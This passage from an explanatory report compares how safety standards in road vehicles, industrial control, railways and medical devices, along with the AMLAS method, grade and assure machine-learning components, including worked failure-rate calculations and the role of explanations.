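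Its main additions are a way to derive safety requirements for a trained model and a life cycle for data sets. The life cycle starts with a safety analysis of the data and continues through requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For the braking camera, the analysis might show that very few pictures include people in wheelchairs. The team would then set a minimum number of such pictures, collect them, count them, and check that they resemble what cars encounter on the road.

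The developer must combine the evidence into an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An ISO clause covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, so a measured error rate is one piece of evidence among several.

The specification seems to link its machine-learning requirements to the ASIL only indirectly. It has a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, but its contents list shows no clause that grades the machine-learning requirements by ASIL. A network would get its ASIL from the vehicle function it serves, and the developer and assessor would have to agree on how much stronger the argument must be at ASIL D than at ASIL A. EASA specifies more of this in advance in its table of objectives. The specification's headings on requirements, data and verification do not mention explainability, so an explanation would probably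 count only as supporting evidence.

ISO also considered a second part with general requirements, but in March 2026 it gave the proposal the stage code 00.98, which marks it as abandoned. The work may not have stopped, because committees sometimes close one project to open another.

### Industrial safety functions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the highest. Unlike an aviation level, each SIL includes a failure target in its definition.

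| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course chapter, shows how engineers can work back from a tolerable risk to a SIL. Suppose a plant has a fire once in ten years, and smoke blocks the escape route in one fire in 20. If the sprinklers also fail, several people could die, and the owner will accept that no more than once in 100,000 years. The highest acceptable chance that the sprinkler system fails is then:

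10⁻⁵ / (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.002

This is in the SIL 2 band. The requirement has to include the number as well as the level, because a system that failed in one fire in 100 would be at the edge of SIL 2 but five times too unreliable for this plant.

Now suppose a camera network detects the flames and starts the sprinklers. To show at 95% confidence that it misses no more than 0.2% of fires, testers would need about 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 fires without a miss. That is realistic, unlike the 30 million flight hours needed to test a hazardous aviation function. The fires would have to be independent, though, so 1,500 pictures of one gas burner would not be enough.

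In practice, engineers calculate the failure probability mainly from random hardware failures. For design errors, IEC 61508 has tables that grade each development technique at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". For hardware, the standard requires a minimum amount of redundancy in addition to the calculation. According to Lundteigen, this keeps engineers who assume failure rates that are too low from producing a design that is too simple.

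### The old advice against AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices. Lundteigen explains that engineers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they can justify it. People often describe the standard less exactly, as a ban on AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) refers to an industry where AI "was previously forbidden", and Lundteigen also writes that the standard does not permit it.

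The advice is also narrower than is often assumed. It is item 5 in the table of software architecture techniques (Table A.2 of Part 3), titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Read literally, it concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, which a flame detector does not do. ISO and IEC are reviewing the item for future editions.

Lundteigen gives better reasons for caution. Under IEC 61508, safety software should have a correct specification and no design faults, be simple enough for people to understand and verify, and behave predictably. The flame detector would have trouble with all four requirements even if the table had no item on AI.

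### Usage levels and technology classes

In 2024, ISO and IEC published more detailed advice as a technical report, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the identical Indian edition. The report's classification scheme has two scales. The first, the usage level, depends on what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

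| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions | A network starts the sprinklers |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A network checks whether a heat sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the logic that starts the sprinklers |
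| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision | A tool suggests test cases for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network spots overheating pumps, so fires become rarer |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A network counts deliveries |

The second scale is the technology class. For Class I technology, engineers can follow the existing safety standards in full. For Class II, engineers can identify extra methods to cover what the existing standards lack. For Class III, nobody knows of such methods.

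Class I technology only has to meet the existing standards at any usage level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C must also meet additional requirements suited to the usage level. For Class III technology at levels A1 to C, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the report. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class because the AI can't affect the safety function. The AI may keep learning in service only at level D.

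Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The code library that multiplies the numbers is usually Class I, while the deep network that runs on it is more likely to be Class II or III. The class also depends on how well engineers understand the learned values. A trained formula with three weights can count as Class I if an engineer can check each weight against known physics. The classification therefore favors readable models, which Rudin also recommends.

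Neither scale includes the SIL. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the level of safety a system must reach does not depend on whether it uses AI. Flame detectors at SIL 1 and SIL 3 could therefore both be A1 and Class II, and their developers would have to work out for themselves how much more evidence SIL 3 requires. The scheme is better at identifying where existing standards are insufficient than at replacing them.

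Designers can often avoid the problem by moving the AI from level A1 to level C. For example, if a conventional heat detector meets SIL 2 on its own and the network can only start the sprinklers sooner, the plant is still as safe as the owner required when the network misses a fire. The owner cannot count the network in the risk calculation, but does not have to prove how rarely it fails.

For designs that rely on several networks, ISO and IEC list ways to make the networks' errors less alike, including separate labelling rules, different training data and different sensors. This supports treating shared labels as a common source of error when engineers split an assurance level.

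### Explanations in TR 5469

ISO and IEC treat explainability as one of several properties that engineers should evaluate according to the risk. Engineers assess whether the information is sufficient, correct, complete, reproducible and understandable to its intended reader. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that a system can give a clear and coherent but inaccurate account of its decisions, which is the problem of faithfulness.

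In the report, ISO and IEC consider it impractical to enforce sufficient explanations for all Class II systems. They expect heat maps to help with verification and audits, especially when a network's decision differs from what its developers intended. They also regard maps of single outputs as useful for debugging unusual cases, regardless of how the model behaves in other cases. But they do not consider an explanation of a network's middle layers enough to justify safety, because unexplained processing in the other layers could invalidate it.

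Users may need explanations too. In one example from the report, an automated car slows down because it has detected black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, can't understand why the car is so cautious, and takes over. A short message about the ice could prevent this without revealing anything about the network's layers.

### The successor to TR 5469

A technical report contains advice only. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, numbered TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. It began as a single document, but ISO/IEC ended that project in May 2024 and divided the work into three parts:

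- Part 1: requirements
- Part 2: guidance
- Part 3: examples of application

The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the guidance in Part 2 will also cover conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system. A designer would use these functions to move a network from usage level A1 to C.

### Railways

European rail software follows EN 50716, which has SIL 1 to 4 and a lower grade called Basic Integrity. Engineers derive the SIL from the highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures, so rail levels, like industrial levels, correspond to numerical failure rates.

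The standard's table of software architecture techniques lists AI and machine learning separately. It makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity. The standard is evidently stricter for safety functions, because its committee considers it too early for "less restrictive provisions" while accepted ways to verify such systems are lacking.

The committee has instead drafted an amendment, which iTeh's *Railway Applications* reproduces. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and publication is planned for April 2027. The amendment adds guidance but no new requirements. It also clarifies that the line on AI applies to software that runs on the railway, so a programmer may use an AI tool to draft test cases if the tool meets the standard's separate rules.

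If a network performs a function with a SIL, such as detecting obstacles ahead of a driverless train, developers would have to write the software that defines and trains it to the usual standard. The committee names four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying a trained network whose structure engineers can't analyse
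- confirming that the network has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and with the lack of causal reasoning

The second problem is similar to the one EASA hopes to ease with explanations. The rail amendment does not require explanations, and iTeh refers readers to TR 5469 for more context.

### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, has three safety classes. Class A software can't cause an injury, Class B software could cause a non-serious one, and Class C software could cause death or serious injury. When engineers choose a class, they assume the software will fail and don't estimate how often. They may consider protection outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off or a clinical procedure.

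A network might flag brain scans with signs of a stroke so that a radiologist reads them first. If it misses one, the patient may wait an hour longer and suffer permanent damage, which suggests Class C. If a radiologist reads every emergency scan within ten minutes anyway, the manufacturer could argue for a lower class. That argument would fail if the hospital came to rely on the flags and let unflagged scans wait.

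IEC 62304 requires more documentation of the software's architecture, design and testing for higher safety classes. It has no separate rules for learned weights and does not exclude them from any class. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had publicly listed more than 1,000 authorised AI devices, while aviation regulators were still working on their first few cases.

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint principles on transparency for these devices. They want manufacturers to tell users and patients what a device is for, how it performs, where its data have gaps and, "when available", how its logic works. The "when available" condition lets a manufacturer offer an opaque network as long as the other information is good. This is close to London's view that evidence of benefit matters more than knowledge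 of the mechanism.

The principles are not binding and don't vary with the IEC 62304 class. An FDA draft guidance of January 2025 is more specific about what manufacturers should submit. It suggests a model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. For such AI, the Act's duty to help users interpret the output would apply from 2 August 2028 under the amended timetable.

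### Arguing from safety requirements

All these schemes begin with a level, whereas AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) begins with the safety requirements of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the method in 2021. Developers build an assurance case in six stages: scope, safety requirements for the model, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage they state a claim, give their reasons for it and attach the evidence.

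The braking system might have to stop a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, before it reaches a pedestrian. If the system takes half a second to respond, the car covers 7 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 12 metres, so the model is required to detect the pedestrian from at least 19 metres away.

The developers then need pictures of pedestrians at 19 metres and beyond, in every condition the system may operate in. They must argue that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and that the test results support the requirement in each condition. If an assessor asks why the data include 2,000 pictures taken in rain, the developers should be able to trace the reason back to the stopping distance.

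AMLAS does not fix a list of objectives for each ASIL or SIL, so it can be used in any industry and discourages developers from doing work only because it is on a list. But without a list, two assessors can disagree about whether the safety argument is strong enough, and the developers who write it have an interest in making it persuasive. A fixed list gives an assessor a minimum to insist on, even if some of its objectives are hard to meet.

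Kaakai and colleagues included AMLAS and UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, in their comparison with the objectives planned for ED-324. Those objectives are the aviation committee's own, so a low score would show that a method omits steps the committee wants, but not that it gives weaker assurance.

Under AMLAS, interpretability is a safety requirement only if it is clearly linked to a safety outcome. A requirement that drivers can understand why their car is slowing for black ice would qualify, because a driver who misunderstands may take over and crash, but a requirement for a heat map that only reassures the assessor would not.

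| Field | Basis of the level | Limit on learned components | Role of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Severity of the failure | EASA will at first accept none at level A or B | Separate objectives for engineers and end users |
| Road: ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Severity, exposure and controllability | No stated ceiling by ASIL | Possible evidence in the assurance argument |
| Industry: IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Risk reduction needed, with a failure target | Advice against AI fault correction above SIL 1; no adequate methods for Class III | One property to evaluate according to risk |
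| Rail: EN 50716 | Tolerable rate of dangerous failures | Restrictive advice for safety functions | Not compulsory under the draft amendment |
| Medicine: IEC 62304 and the 2024 principles | Severity of injury, allowing for outside protection | None | Information for users, with the model's logic "when available" |
| AMLAS, any field | No levels of its own | None | Needed only where it affects safety |
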